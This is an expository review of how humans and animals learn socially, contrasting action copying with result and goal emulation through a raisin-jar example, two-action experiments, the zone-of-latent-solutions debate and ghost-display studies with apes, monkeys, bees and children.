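# Goal emulation versus action copying in human and animal social learning

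## What a learner can take from watching another

Social learning is learning from watching another individual, interacting with it, or finding what it has left behind. Biologists and psychologists have found it in insects, fish, birds and rodents as well as in people. *The pervasive role of social learning in primate lifetime development* (Whiten and van de Waal, 2018) reviews evidence that it shapes what young monkeys and apes eat, how they handle their food and which tools they use. Much of the research is about the difference between two ways of learning from a demonstrator, the individual being watched. The learner can copy the demonstrator's actions, which researchers call imitation, or work out what the actions were for and reach that goal in its own way, which they call goal emulation. Children do both, and will even copy steps that visibly achieve nothing, while other apes tend to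 leave such steps out. The choice matters most when the learner's situation differs from the demonstrator's, because a copied action may not work there and a learner who emulates the goal may have guessed it wrongly.

### A child, an adult and a jar

A three-year-old watches an adult open a jar of raisins. The adult taps the table twice with a spoon, presses down on the lid with a flat palm, twists it to the left, lifts it off and eats a raisin. Later, the child opens the jar alone. At least nine different processes could explain this success, some of them very simple. One way to distinguish them is to imagine that the child had instead been given a taller jar, whose lid has no thread and flips up on a hinge once a clip is undone.

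The most modest influence is social facilitation. Company can raise an animal's arousal, which makes it more likely to stumble on a solution by itself. Zentall (2012), in *Perspectives on Observational Learning in Animals*, describes a rat that explores more when another rat is present and so comes across a lever that delivers food. Company can also calm a frightened animal enough for it to explore a strange place. A child who learned this way would have picked up nothing about jars from the other person, and would fiddle with the hinged jar, the old jar or the spoon with the same extra energy.

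In local enhancement, the demonstrator draws the learner's attention to a place. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz noted in 1935 that ducks in a pen may ignore a hole large enough to escape through unless they happen to be near another duck as it leaves. A child learning this way would go to the end of the table where the adult sat, handle whatever jar stood there, and overlook the original jar if it was now on a shelf. In stimulus enhancement, the learner's attention is drawn to an object instead, and extends to objects that look like it. Zentall (2006), in *Imitation*, illustrates this with experiments in which the demonstrator and observer have separate levers in adjacent chambers. Because the levers look alike, attention to the demonstrator's lever makes the observer more likely to notice its own, even though it should, if anything, be a distraction. A child learning this way would notice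 the hinged jar to the extent that it looked like the first one, and would have to learn the rest by trial and error.

In observational conditioning, the learner also comes to associate an object with something good or bad that happened to the demonstrator. Monkeys raised in a laboratory become afraid of snakes after seeing a wild-born monkey react with fear to one. Seeing only the snake or only the frightened monkey does not have this effect, and monkeys that see the same reaction to a flower do not learn to fear flowers. Similarly, a child who watches an adult open a jar of raisins would associate the jar with raisins and eagerly approach a similar one, but still have no idea how to open it. If the jar had been empty, it might still have drawn the child's attention, but there would have been no treat to associate with it.

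A learner who picks up affordances begins to learn about mechanism. An affordance is what an object allows an agent to do with it. Zentall's example is a person who learns how a door works by seeing someone turn the knob and push. The observer can learn this without wanting to leave the room at the time. The child at the table might learn that this lid comes off by turning, and could use that fact on any screw-top jar, gripping the lid with a cloth or holding the lid still and turning the glass, but not on the hinged jar.

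Emulating results requires less knowledge of the mechanism. Tomasello (2016), in *Cultural Learning Redux*, explains this kind of emulation with the opening of a jar. The child notices that the jar opens, ignores the actions that opened it, and tries to produce the same result with its own strategies. Faced with the hinged lid, such a child would pry, shake or bang until the jar was open. A child who emulates the goal instead considers what the adult wanted. If the adult wanted raisins, the child can take them from an open packet beside the jar. Result emulation and goal emulation are hard to tell apart after a successful demonstration, because the result and the goal coincide. The difference shows when the adult struggles with a stuck lid and gives up. The child then has no result to reproduce, and one who opens the jar anyway may have relied on the adult's intention.

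Imitation includes copying the form of the movements, such as the flat palm, the push and the turn to the left. A child who relied on it alone would press and twist a lid that needs neither, and would fail. Overimitation is copying steps that the learner could see are unnecessary, so an overimitating child would tap the table with the spoon before starting on either jar. It can overlap with the other categories because it is defined by which steps the child copies, however the child reproduces them. Tapping the table with a knuckle instead of the spoon would usually count too. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality Theory* points out that studies of overimitation have paid little attention to whether children reproduce the needless steps through emulation or by matching the form of the movement.

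Children and animals can use several of these processes in one episode, so swapping the jar is more useful for ruling out explanations than for proving one. For example, a child who briefly presses and twists the hinged lid and then works the clip has probably used two or three of these processes.

### Where the terms came from

Imitation is the older term, and researchers long defined it by exclusion. In 1956 the ethologist William Thorpe described true imitation as the copying of a "novel or improbable act" for which the animal has no instinctive tendency, a definition quoted in the encyclopedia article *Imitative learning*. Zentall observes that novelty is nearly impossible to establish, since a pigeon may never have seen a particular red light but has certainly pecked at things before. Improbability is easier to test, because researchers can count how often animals perform the act without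 a demonstration. Zentall therefore treats as imitation whatever matching remains after motivation, attention and simple conditioning have failed to explain it. The drawback of this definition is that less behavior counts as imitation each time someone describes another simple process that could explain it.

The child psychologist David Wood coined the term "emulation" in 1988 to describe children who achieve a result they saw someone else achieve, but by means nobody had shown them. Two years later, Michael Tomasello used the term to explain one of his earlier results with chimpanzees. According to Carpenter and Call's *Comparing the imitative skills of children and nonhuman apes*, chimpanzees who watched another chimpanzee pull in food with a T-shaped tool learned to use the tool, while a control group that saw no demonstration did not. However, the observers failed to copy the demonstrator's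 two-step method. Tomasello concluded that they had learned about the tool and the food, but not about the movements.

The fit with Wood's idea was imperfect from the start. Wood's children invented a method of their own, whereas the chimpanzees, when the food lay where only the two-step method would free it, simply did not get it. Tomasello's own wording also moved, from learning that a tool can bring food in 1987 to learning the affordances of another animal's behaviour in 1996. By 2005 the psychologists Chi-Tai Huang and Tony Charman could list four things that went by the name of emulation:

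- end-state emulation, in which seeing an outcome prompts the observer to bring it about;
- goal emulation, in which the observer also attributes that outcome to the demonstrator as a goal;
- affordance learning;
- object movement reenactment, in which the observer reproduces how an object moved. A child doing this with the jar would try to make the lid travel leftwards and up, with whatever grip came to hand.

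Even the term "goal emulation" has more than one meaning. Zentall reports its use for cases where an animal understands that a tool can bring a reward but not how, and prefers to call this "outcome emulation". In this usage, the animal need not have any idea what the demonstrator wanted. Carpenter and Call use "goal emulation" more strictly, for reproducing what the demonstrator was trying to accomplish, whether or not the demonstrator succeeded.

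### Three sources of information

In *Three sources of information in social learning*, the comparative psychologists Call and Carpenter (2002) responded to these many labels by proposing to classify the information available to an observer before classifying the learning processes. An observer can learn about the demonstrator's actions, their results, and the goal behind them. In their later article, they compare the older vocabulary to a chemistry that starts from molecules. In this comparison, emulation and mimicry are compounds, and the three kinds of information are the elements. Most of the established terms can then be described as combinations of these elements.

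| What the learner takes | Usual name | The child at the original jar |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Mimicry | Presses and twists, with no interest in whether the lid moves |
| Result | Emulation | Gets the jar open somehow |
| Goal | Goal emulation | Gets at the raisins after seeing the adult try and fail |
| Action and result | Outcome-sensitive imitation | Presses and twists because that takes the lid off |
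| Action and goal | Blind imitation | Presses and twists to get raisins, without having learned what the movements do to the lid |
| Action, result and goal | Imitative learning | Presses and twists to take the lid off and get raisins, as the adult did |

Their list omits an ordinary combination, in which the learner takes away the result and the goal but not the action. For example, a child might see an adult open a jar, understand why the adult wanted it open, and then open it a different way. Most researchers would also call this goal emulation.

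The evidence fits poorly with ranking forms of social learning by cleverness, with social facilitation at the bottom, emulation somewhere in the middle and imitation at the top. Defining imitation as what remains after simpler explanations are ruled out encourages this ranking. Japanese quail that watch another quail work a treadle with its beak or its foot tend to use the same body part, while chimpanzees in many food-getting tasks attend mainly to results, so the ranking would place quail above chimpanzees. *Feathered Lectures*, a study of kea parrots, describes the standard categories as partially overlapping and not hierarchical. *The direct perception hypothesis* argues for the reverse order because an observer can see the movements, which should make them fairly easy to copy, whereas an emulator has to come up with a means that nobody displayed. Call and Carpenter similarly suggested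 that it would be harder to teach a robot to emulate than to imitate.

Sorting social learning by the information a learner takes from watching avoids the ranking. It also allows for learners who change what they attend to between tasks or attempts, as Carpenter and Call stress. Infants copy actions in some experiments and ignore them in others. Calling them "imitators" hides what both sets of results have in common, which is attention to goals. Calling a whole species "emulators" has the same problem.

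The scheme's inventors acknowledge several of its limitations. Each element can be subdivided. An action can mean a general movement, a style, or the exact position of the fingers, and a result can mean the open jar alone or the open jar plus an understanding of why it opened. In 2003 they added context as a fourth component because circumstances alter the other three. If a lid is stuck, the right action for the right goal yields no result, and if the food at the end of a rake is rotten, the person pulling the rake presumably has some other goal. Social facilitation and enhancement do not fit the scheme because they carry no information about actions, results or goals. Leaving them out is arguably correct, but it means the scheme covers only part of what happens when one animal watches another.

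### When the observer cannot see why

The child may not be able to tell which of the adult's steps mattered. This problem is called causal opacity: an observer cannot see how, or whether, a step contributes to the result. The push with the flat palm is causally opaque. It engages a mechanism inside a child-resistant cap and does nothing on an ordinary cap, but the two look the same from across the table. The taps on the table are easier to rule out, because the child can see that the spoon never touches the jar. If the adult had tapped the lid instead, the child could not have told whether the taps helped, since a knock sometimes loosens a tight lid.

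So opacity depends on the observer's knowledge as much as on the object. It also fixes where overimitation begins. A learner who copies an opaque step is being careful, and may have good reason: people in many African and South American societies cut, soak and dry cassava in a long sequence that removes its cyanide, with little insight into how the steps work, and a cook who kept only the steps with an obvious purpose could poison the family. Only when the learner could tell that a step was idle does copying it call for a special explanation. (Zentall's "opaque imitation" is something else, namely copying a movement that one cannot see oneself make, such as scratching one's head.)

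### Policies and reward functions

Two terms from the study of artificial learners correspond roughly to imitation and goal emulation. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation, such as pressing and twisting a lid if it is tight and lifting it if it is loose. A reward function assigns a number to each situation or outcome according to how good it is, such as 1 for raisins in the hand and 0 for anything else. A learner who has a reward function and knows what each action leads to can work out a policy by looking for the actions that lead to the highest reward. Copying actions resembles learning a policy, because the learner acquires what to do and need not know what it is for. A learner who infers a goal acquires a standard of success, which resembles a reward function, and must find the actions unaided. At the hinged jar, the copied policy still gives "press and twist", which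 no longer works. The reward function still assigns 1 to raisins, but it helps only a child who can work out the clip.

The parallel is loose in several places. A policy covers every situation, but the child has seen only one run in one situation, so the copied sequence doesn't cover a lid that sticks. Some emulators learn neither a new goal nor a fixed routine. A child who already wanted raisins and discovers that lids unscrew has learned only what an action leads to, which is a separate ingredient in any such calculation. A demonstration also doesn't single out one reward function. The adult's behaviour fits a wish for raisins, a wish for an empty jar and a wish to show the child how lids work, so a learner needs some principle for choosing among them, such as asking which goal would make a sensible planner act that way (inverse planning).

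Goal emulation is harder to distinguish from action copying when the goal includes the action itself. Lopes, Melo and colleagues give a minimal example in *A computational model of social-learning mechanisms*. There are two states, X and Y, and two actions, A and B, either of which leads from X to Y. The demonstrator uses A. The part of their mathematical model that considers only the final state scores both actions 1. The part that infers intentions scores A as 1 and B as 0, because the demonstrator could have used B but didn't, which makes "reach Y using A" a more likely goal than "reach Y". A reward function can represent this by assigning value to the action used as well as to the final state. A learner with that reward function copies the action faithfully because it has inferred that using A is part of the goal.

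## Tests of whether animals copy actions or results

When an animal solves a problem after watching another, it is as hard to tell what it learned as it was with the child and the jar. Experimenters narrow the possibilities with the two-action method, in which demonstrators produce the same result in two ways. One group of observers might watch a demonstrator slide a door open to get food, while another group watches a demonstrator lift the same door. Each observer then has a turn alone, and the experimenter counts how many use each method. Both groups have had company, seen a demonstrator at the door, and learned that there is food behind it, so social facilitation and the two kinds of enhancement should affect them equally. If the first group mostly slides the door and the second mostly lifts it, they have learned something about how the demonstrator opened it. Experimenters can use a third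 group that sees no demonstration to find out whether watching helps at all and which method the animals prefer on their own.

They may not have learned the action, though. A sliding door moves sideways and a lifted door moves up, so an observer could copy the door's movement without watching the demonstrator's hand. The quail experiment avoids this problem because the treadle goes down in much the same way whether the bird uses its beak or its foot. Dawson and Foss had used a similar idea in 1965 with budgerigars, which watched another bird uncover a food cup with its beak or its foot.

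Scent cues may explain an apparent case of imitation in rats. In 1990 Cecilia Heyes and Gerard Dawson let rats watch another rat push a joystick to the left or right for food. The observers later tended to push it in the same direction. But Heyes and other colleagues reported in 1999 that demonstrators leave their scent on the joystick, and that this could account for the bias. To remove such cues, experimenters who tested bumblebees on a puzzle box in 2024 wiped each box with alcohol before a bee could use it again.

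### Rakes, bolts and tubes

The best-known early result with apes comes from *Processes of social learning in the tool use of chimpanzees* (1993), in which Nagell and colleagues gave chimpanzees and two-year-old children a rakelike tool and put something desirable out of reach. A human demonstrator used the tool one way for some of them and another way for others. The children copied the method they saw. The chimpanzees behaved the same after either demonstration but did better than chimpanzees that had seen none, so they had presumably learned that the tool could bring the object in. In *The social learning of tool use by orangutans (Pongo pygmaeus)*, Call and Tomasello repeated the test with sixteen orangutans, eight for each method, and again found no difference between the groups. With only eight animals per group, the test could have missed a modest tendency to copy. A follow-up made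 it more convincing that the orangutans had learned what the tool could do. When they could see the demonstrator handle one end of the tool, but not the tool and food moving at the other, they did no better than animals that had seen nothing.

In 1996 Andrew Whiten and colleagues tested chimpanzees with an "artificial fruit", a box with fastenings that an animal has to remove to reach the food. In one condition a human twisted a bolt before taking it out, although the twist did nothing to free it. Some chimpanzees twisted the bolt too, and Whiten's team concluded that they were copying actions. Tomasello objected that they might have learned only a fact about the bolt, that it could be twisted. The same objection applies to almost any task with objects, since nearly every action on an object also moves it. Researchers have tried to address this objection with ghost displays, in which the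 parts move without anyone acting on them, and with Horner and Whiten's transparent box, in which the observer can see that a step is useless.

Call, Carpenter and Tomasello (2005), in *Copying results and copying actions in the process of social learning*, separated the action in a demonstration from its result. They made a plastic tube that opened either by pulling a cap off the end or by breaking it in the middle, and assigned 50 chimpanzees and 48 children, aged about two and a half, to one of four conditions. One group saw a full demonstration. A second saw only the action, because the experimenters had secretly made the demonstrator's tube impossible to open. A third saw only the result, tubes that were already open, and a fourth received a tube with no demonstration. The chimpanzees watched other chimpanzees, in some cases their own mothers, and the children watched an adult human.

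The chimpanzees opened the tube about equally often in all four conditions. Those that found an open tube tended to open theirs in the same place. Those that watched another chimpanzee fail to remove the caps tended to break the tube in the middle, and those that watched one fail to break the middle tended to remove the caps, so they were using the demonstrator's actions as evidence about what would not work. They rarely used those actions themselves. Two of the ten that succeeded after a full demonstration had used the demonstrator's action, as had one of the eight that succeeded after watching a failure. Including unsuccessful attempts, 15% of the chimpanzees given a tube with no introduction tried the demonstrator's action, compared with 48% in the other three conditions. But chimpanzees that had only found an open tube produced those actions about as often as the others, even though they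 had not seen anyone perform them.

The children opened the tube more often when they had seen an adult's actions, and a failed attempt helped them as much as a successful one. An open tube on the floor was little help. Of the fifteen children who bent or twisted the tube after seeing the adult do one or the other, fourteen used the action they had seen. When the seven children who did something else are included, the rate is 64%, compared with 33% among children who had seen no actions, and the difference was not statistically significant.

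In the failure condition, the demonstrator's tube could not open but the learner's could, so the condition is also a small test of what learners do when their situation differs from the demonstrator's. The children persisted with the failed action, and the chimpanzees switched to a different one. Either approach could work, but this is a weak test of which is better because most chimpanzees could open the tube without help. The comparison between species was also uneven, because the adult repeated one exaggerated movement for the children, such as a large twist of the wrist, while the chimpanzee demonstrators tried other actions when their usual one failed.

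Chimpanzees can pass a two-action test. Horner and colleagues (2006) trained one chimpanzee to lift a door and another to slide it, then let each method pass from animal to animal along chains of six and five chimpanzees. The last chimpanzee in each chain used the same method as the first. Several chimpanzees discovered one of the methods without a demonstrator, so the demonstrations seem to have determined which of two easy methods the observers used. Seeing the door move could have had the same effect as seeing the demonstrator's actions.

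### "Do as I do"

Asking an ape to copy a gesture avoids the problems that moving objects create. If the demonstrator touches the back of its own head, the ape has no door or bolt to learn about and no useful result to reproduce. In the mid-twentieth century, Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee named Viki in their home and taught her to copy actions on request. Later researchers standardized this procedure. They first reward an ape for matching a set of training actions, then test it on actions outside that set.

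Subiaul (2016), in *What's Special about Human Imitation?*, reviewed tests of whether apes can copy actions. Deborah Custance and colleagues trained two young chimpanzees in two or three 30- to 40-minute sessions a day, five days a week, for several months. Two independent raters agreed that the chimpanzees had reproduced nearly half of the demonstrated actions. The chimpanzees did as well with actions they could not see themselves perform as with those they could. Chantek, a language-trained orangutan, did better in a repeat of the experiment, scoring between 67% and 100% on actions such as touching a part of the body.

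So apes can match actions, at least after this training, but it is less clear how far the ability extends. Subiaul concludes that apes of every background are best at copying actions they already know, and do poorly compared with children on new actions and on gestures without objects. Matching a familiar action may require only that seeing it prompts the animal to do it, whereas the animal has to put a new action together from what it saw.

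Apes without such training have done worse. Tennie, Call and Tomasello (2012), in *Untrained Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes schweinfurthii) Fail to Imitate Novel Actions*, argued that earlier work had relied too heavily on problem-solving tasks, which mix information about actions with information about objects. Their chimpanzees did not copy the new actions they were shown. Buttelmann, Carpenter and colleagues (2013), in *Chimpanzees, Pan troglodytes, recognize successful actions, but fail to imitate them*, found that chimpanzees could tell when a human was using an action that worked but still did not use it themselves, so the reason may not be a failure to notice what the demonstrator was doing.

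### The zone of latent solutions

Wild chimpanzee groups differ in their tools and feeding techniques, which is surprising if chimpanzees rarely copy actions. *The zone of latent solutions and its relevance to understanding ape cultures* (Tennie, Bandini and colleagues, 2020) sets out one explanation. It proposes that apes learn socially, but only within a "zone of latent solutions", the set of techniques that each member of a species could invent alone under suitable conditions. On this account, a young chimpanzee that sees its mother eating nuts learns that nuts are food ("know-what") and that the place with the stones is worth a visit ("know-where"). It then works out by itself how to crack the nuts ("know-how"). Supporters of the hypothesis doubt that apes copy know-how. Groups can still end up with different habits, because social learning draws their members' attention to different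 foods and tools.

The strongest evidence for this hypothesis comes from captive apes that invent, with no demonstration, what their wild relatives do. Captive chimpanzees have worked out how to crack nuts and scoop algae with sticks, and captive gorillas have worked out how to process nettles. Wild apes may have invented these behaviors individually too. The hypothesis is also consistent with the two-action results, because animals without a demonstrator usually invent both methods, so a demonstration may only influence which one an observer adopts. Direct attempts to teach apes something harder have often failed. For *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn*, researchers tried six kinds of social information, including full demonstrations by humans, and no chimpanzee learned to make sharp stone tools, though only four were tested. In *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot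 Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying*, published in 2025, proponents of the hypothesis argued that the human ancestors who made early stone tools could also have reinvented the techniques individually.

It is hard to find out what an animal could have invented on its own, because when one fails, a longer trial or a more motivated animal might give a different result. *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use* describes five chimpanzees that invented part of a sequence when tested alone, while some members of another group without a demonstrator eventually discovered all of it. A team led by Kathelijne Koops gave wild chimpanzees nuts and stones for over a year, saw no nut cracking, and concluded that individual chimpanzees could not invent the skill. Proponents of the hypothesis answered that the chimpanzees may not have wanted the nuts, and that only one of those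 that visited was at the best age to learn. These criticisms of the test were reasonable, but such objections make the hypothesis hard to refute in practice.

### Two challenges from 2024

van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, tried to meet these objections at a sanctuary in Zambia. They put a food dispenser in the enclosures of two groups, 66 chimpanzees in all. To work it, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer against a spring, hold it open, put the ball in a hole and let the drawer go back. About 75 balls lay around the box. In three months, no chimpanzee managed it, and the caretakers found no balls inside during another eight months of looser checks. Motivation seems to have been adequate, since chimpanzees in both groups broke the lid off and ate the peanuts.

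The researchers then trained one female from each group in eight sessions of about 20 minutes and let the others watch her over two months. Fourteen learned to work the dispenser, and each had been within a metre and a half of at least nine successes before first succeeding. Watching was not enough to ensure learning. Rachel succeeded after nine observations and went on to do it 926 times, while Renate watched 406 successes and never solved it.

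To test whether observation affected learning, the researchers used network-based diffusion analysis, a statistical method that compares the order in which individuals learn with the record of who watched whom. It estimates *s*, the amount that each observed success adds to the rate of learning, as a multiple of the rate for a chimpanzee learning alone. After *n* observations, the rate is 1 + *sn* times the solitary rate. The lower limit for *s* was 0.461, so ten observations would make learning at least 5.61 times as fast. The upper limit was infinite, and the share of learning due to social transmission could have been anywhere from 18.5% to 100%. Observation was associated with starting to handle the box sooner and with solving it sooner after starting. The second association matters more, because interest in the box alone would explain the first.

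The two phases differed in more than the presence of a demonstrator, however. In the second, the dispenser hung on the mesh of the building, and an experimenter stood by to supply the food. No group had this arrangement without a skilled chimpanzee to watch. The match between observing and learning makes the new arrangement unlikely to be the whole explanation, but a control group would have ruled that out more directly.

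Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) obtained a similar result with bees in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*. To reach sugar solution, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way and then push a red tab to turn the lid. Pushing the blue tab brought no reward. Three colonies had access to closed boxes, two for 36 hours and one for 72, but no bee opened a box. Even the demonstrators learned the first step only after the experimenters hid a temporary reward under the blue tab. Yet five of fifteen observers learned the whole sequence from a trained bee without that reward, after at most about 13 hours of exposure.

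Demonstrator bees moved the two tabs in different ways. Some pushed the blue tab, walked or flew around, and then pushed the red one. None of their five observers learned. Others squeezed through the gap between the tabs and moved both in a continuous path, and five of their ten observers learned. Observers often walked so close behind the demonstrator that they made the same loops. Those that learned did this for longer on average, although the difference was not statistically significant. Bridges and colleagues suggest that a following bee makes the same movement and can associate it with the sugar at the end, which would reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour without imitation.

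### Learning without inventing, and without copying

An animal that learns something it failed to invent has not necessarily copied actions. The bees could have learned by being in the right place as the demonstrator moved. The chimpanzees could have learned that the ball goes in the drawer, which is information about objects and results, and used their own movements to put it there. Van Leeuwen and colleagues did not train demonstrators to work the dispenser in two ways, and they leave to later studies whether the chimpanzees copied know-how or used simpler forms of social learning. A drawer that opened equally well by hand or foot would have provided better evidence about whether they copied actions.

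Whiten regards the broader case against the zone of latent solutions hypothesis as settled. In *Diverse species readily acquire copies of novel actions* (2024), Whiten cites more than 20 studies of mammals, birds, fish and insects in which animals socially learned actions that none acquired alone. Many of these studies used two alternative actions and found that observers matched the one they had seen. Thornton and Mesoudi also reject the hypothesis's assumptions in *Untenable propositions and alternative avenues*. Tennie, the hypothesis's leading proponent, does not concede, and in *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* (2026), Kalan and Tennie describe the question of whether apes spontaneously copy know-how as unanswered. They add that many researchers now think either imitation or emulation could support a humanlike culture. If so, evidence that apes can learn things they would not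 invent alone would weaken the hypothesis without showing whether they copy actions or results.

*Culture is critical in driving orangutan diet development past individual potentials* (2025) concerns the range of foods orangutans know. An orangutan might be able to discover any one food alone but never have time to discover them all, so culture could extend its diet even if it copied no techniques. In *Chimpanzees socially learn non-instrumental behaviour from conspecifics*, van Leeuwen (2025) looked at behaviour with no practical purpose. Such behaviour is promising evidence for action copying because it gives an emulator no useful result to aim for. In an earlier example, a chimpanzee put grass in its ear and others in its group then did the same. It is hard to rule out that the others reinvented this after the first chimpanzee drew their attention to grass and ears, but reinvention seems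 less likely here than with a food box.

### Which apes, and whose demonstrations

The two-action method can show whether apes with a particular history matched a particular demonstrator, but generalising to a species is harder. The primatologist Christophe Boesch argued that comparisons with children put apes at a disadvantage. Many of the apes had grown up in deprived conditions, some in medical facilities. They often watched a human, while the children watched a member of their own species, with no bars between them.

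Researchers have tested several of these objections. Kalan and Tennie report that apes did not copy actions even when trained apes demonstrated them, and that children still copied from behind a barrier. Sanctuary chimpanzees and apes without a laboratory background also failed to copy. These results make it less likely that any one of these conditions explains the apes' failure, but they do not rule out an effect of captivity as a whole. Captivity may also improve apes' performance, since orangutans in zoos watch one another closely more often than wild orangutans do.

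Rearing by humans has a clearer effect. In one comparison that Subiaul describes, apes raised among people copied many simple actions on objects, such as spinning them or standing them up, while apes raised by their own kind failed to copy most of them. Children of 30 months were still almost twice as accurate as the human-reared apes. Sauciuc and Persson (2023), in *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, describe a similar pattern for pointing, which apes with more experience of people understand better. A human upbringing may create abilities that other apes lack, or it may teach apes to attend to people and give them more practice with human objects. Brain scans of apes before and after training in imitation have also found structural changes that accompany better copying. The success of a chimpanzee trained to "do as I do" is therefore good evidence of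 what chimpanzees can learn to do, but weaker evidence of what they do among themselves in the wild.

Observations in the wild avoid human demonstrators but lack most of the controls used in experiments. Whiten and van de Waal describe four ways that vervet monkey mothers cleaned sandy grapes, such as rubbing them in their hands or on the ground. Infants tended to use their own mother's method. Japanese macaques also remove louse eggs from fur in styles that run in families. Inheritance probably doesn't explain this, because when one matriarch changed her style, her daughters and granddaughters soon changed theirs. They could have copied her finger movements, or seen how the egg came off the hair and worked out for themselves how to move it that way.

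## Ghost displays: showing the result without anyone acting

It is hard to tell what the young macaques copied because the groomer's fingers and the louse egg move together. A ghost display separates the two. Experimenters move the parts of a device with no visible demonstrator, often by pulling on fishing line, and then give the observer a turn. If the lid of the raisin jar turned and rose by itself, a child who then unscrewed it could have learned from the lid's movement but not from a person's actions. If children unscrewed the jar only after watching an adult, something about the adult must have mattered. Researchers first used such displays in the 1970s, although the name dates from 2002.

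Learning from a ghost display counts as emulation in the broad sense, but not necessarily as goal emulation, because a child can make a lid rise without supposing that anybody wanted the raisins.

In *Dissecting the mechanisms of squirrel monkey (Saimiri boliviensis) social learning*, Hopper, Holmes and colleagues (2013) used a typical device, a box with a small door that slides left or right to uncover a mealworm. Some animals will open a sliding door without help, so the direction matters as well as the success, as in the two-action method. An observer that pushes the door in the direction it saw the door move by itself has probably learned from the movement.

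A live demonstration differs from an untouched box in several ways at once, so a complete experiment needs more than two groups:

| Group | Parts move | Companion present | Companion works the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstration | No | No | No |
| Companion alone | No | Yes | No |
| Ghost display | Yes | No | No |
| Ghost display beside a passive companion | Yes | Yes | No |
| Full demonstration | Yes | Yes | Yes |

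The best test of whether actions matter compares a full demonstration with a ghost display that the observer watches beside a passive companion. Many studies omit the companion, so the observer watches the ghost display alone. Any difference between the groups could then be due to the presence of another individual rather than its actions.

### Doors and blocks

Young children can learn from simple ghost displays. *The Ghosts in the Computer* (Subiaul, Vonk and Rutherford, 2011) reports successes in children as young as 17 months. In Huang and Charman's 2005 experiments, children copied a block's movement whether a person moved it or it moved by itself. Several other studies had found that children copy actions more readily than results, but Thompson and Russell's 2004 study of the ghost condition is a recognised exception.

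In *Push or pull*, Tennie, Call and Tomasello (2006) compared children aged 12 to 24 months with all four kinds of great ape. Some subjects watched a demonstrator push or pull a door to open a box, while others saw the door open by itself in one of those directions. The two-year-olds matched the direction of the ghost door. Most of the apes opened the box, but neither the demonstrator nor the moving door influenced how they did it.

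This is weak evidence that apes don't emulate, because the apes opened the box just as well when they had seen nothing and so had little reason to use either demonstration. They also failed to match the live demonstrator, so the experiment can't show whether apes learn more from actions or from results. *Capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella) do not match the actions of a ghost* (Calcutt, 2012) has the same problem, since the monkeys matched neither the ghost display nor the live demonstrators. Without the live demonstrations for comparison, either study might have seemed to show that the animals needed a demonstrator.

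Chimpanzees did better with a sliding door. Hopper (2008), in *Dissection of observational learning among chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children (Homo sapiens)*, reported the first evidence from a ghost display that chimpanzees can emulate. Children who saw the same kind of display also seemed to emulate. Chimpanzees that saw the ghost display copied less than those that saw a full demonstration, and according to *Evidence for Emulation in Chimpanzees in Social Settings*, they copied only when the ghost display included a companion.

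### Harder tasks

The result was different with a tool. Hopper, Spiteri and colleagues (2007), in *Experimental studies of traditions and underlying transmission processes in chimpanzees*, gave chimpanzees a device that released food if they used a stick to lift part of it or to poke it. Lifting spread through a group in which one trained chimpanzee demonstrated it, but did not appear in a group whose demonstrator poked or among chimpanzees without a demonstrator. The researchers then showed some chimpanzees the lifting part moving by itself, and showed others the part moving with the stick attached. Neither display was enough for the chimpanzees to learn to lift.

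Children also find ghost displays less useful when the task is difficult. In *Observational learning of tool use in children* (2010), they succeeded less often with a complex tool after a ghost display than after a live demonstration. A general inability to emulate is therefore unlikely to be the only reason the chimpanzees failed. A learner who sees a door slide can guess how to move it, but one who sees a part rise with a stick attached still has to work out how to hold the stick and where to push.

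In *Two-year-old children copy more reliably and more often than nonhuman great apes*, Tennie, Greve and colleagues (2010) suggest that a demonstration helps only within a "copying zone". The learner can ignore the demonstration if the task is too easy, and can't use it if the task is too hard. The zone may be narrower for apes than for children. This is a reasonable explanation of the conflicting results, but it is hard to test because researchers cannot easily tell beforehand whether a task lies in the zone. Tennie and colleagues therefore tested apes and children on many boxes of varying difficulty.

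A later study, *The importance of witnessed agency in chimpanzee social learning of tool use*, gave one set of chimpanzees a series of increasingly social demonstrations of a tool task. None of them solved it by trial and error or after a ghost display, even though they were in a group. They had limited success after watching a human and then a video of a chimpanzee. By the end of the final phase, in which they could watch live chimpanzees use the tool, 83% had succeeded. Because the live demonstrations came last, the chimpanzees had already seen the device work many times, and some of what they learned earlier may have helped them.

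### Copying an order of pictures

Ghost displays can also be used for tasks in which the exact movements are irrelevant. Subiaul and colleagues trained two rhesus macaques to touch photographs on a screen in a particular order. The photographs changed position on every trial, so a monkey that repeated another's hand movements would touch the wrong ones. Both macaques learned new orders faster after watching an expert monkey than by trial and error. *Social learning in humans and other animals* describes this as "cognitive imitation", because the monkey copies a rule instead of a sequence of movements. The macaques did not learn from a ghost display, in which the computer highlighted the photographs in the right order with no other monkey there.

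A later experiment showed that macaques can learn without watching another monkey. In *Macaque monkeys learn by observation in the ghost display condition*, they learned from a computer's choices when those choices were clearly linked to the reward they received. The earlier macaques may have failed because the highlighting gave them too little reason to care which picture came next, rather than because they needed another monkey to learn from.

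People can learn picture orders from a computer too. Subiaul (2006) found that autistic participants learned them faster from demonstrations, including a ghost display, than by trial and error. Their performance did not differ significantly from that of typically developing participants. In *The Ghosts in the Computer*, four-year-olds had to touch three pictures in order. The computer showed them the full order three times, flashing a black border around each picture in turn. The test was whether they got all three right on their first attempt, which they would do about one time in six by guessing.

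Some of the children first spent about five minutes learning how the task worked with a different set of pictures. After the ghost display, 43% to 50% of them were right first time, depending on the group, compared with 57% to 69% after watching a person. Only one of the three groups did significantly better after the ghost display than by trial and error. Another sixty children had no training, and after the ghost display only 5% to 11% were right. Untrained children who watched a person touch the pictures, with the border flashing around each one, were right 65% of the time.

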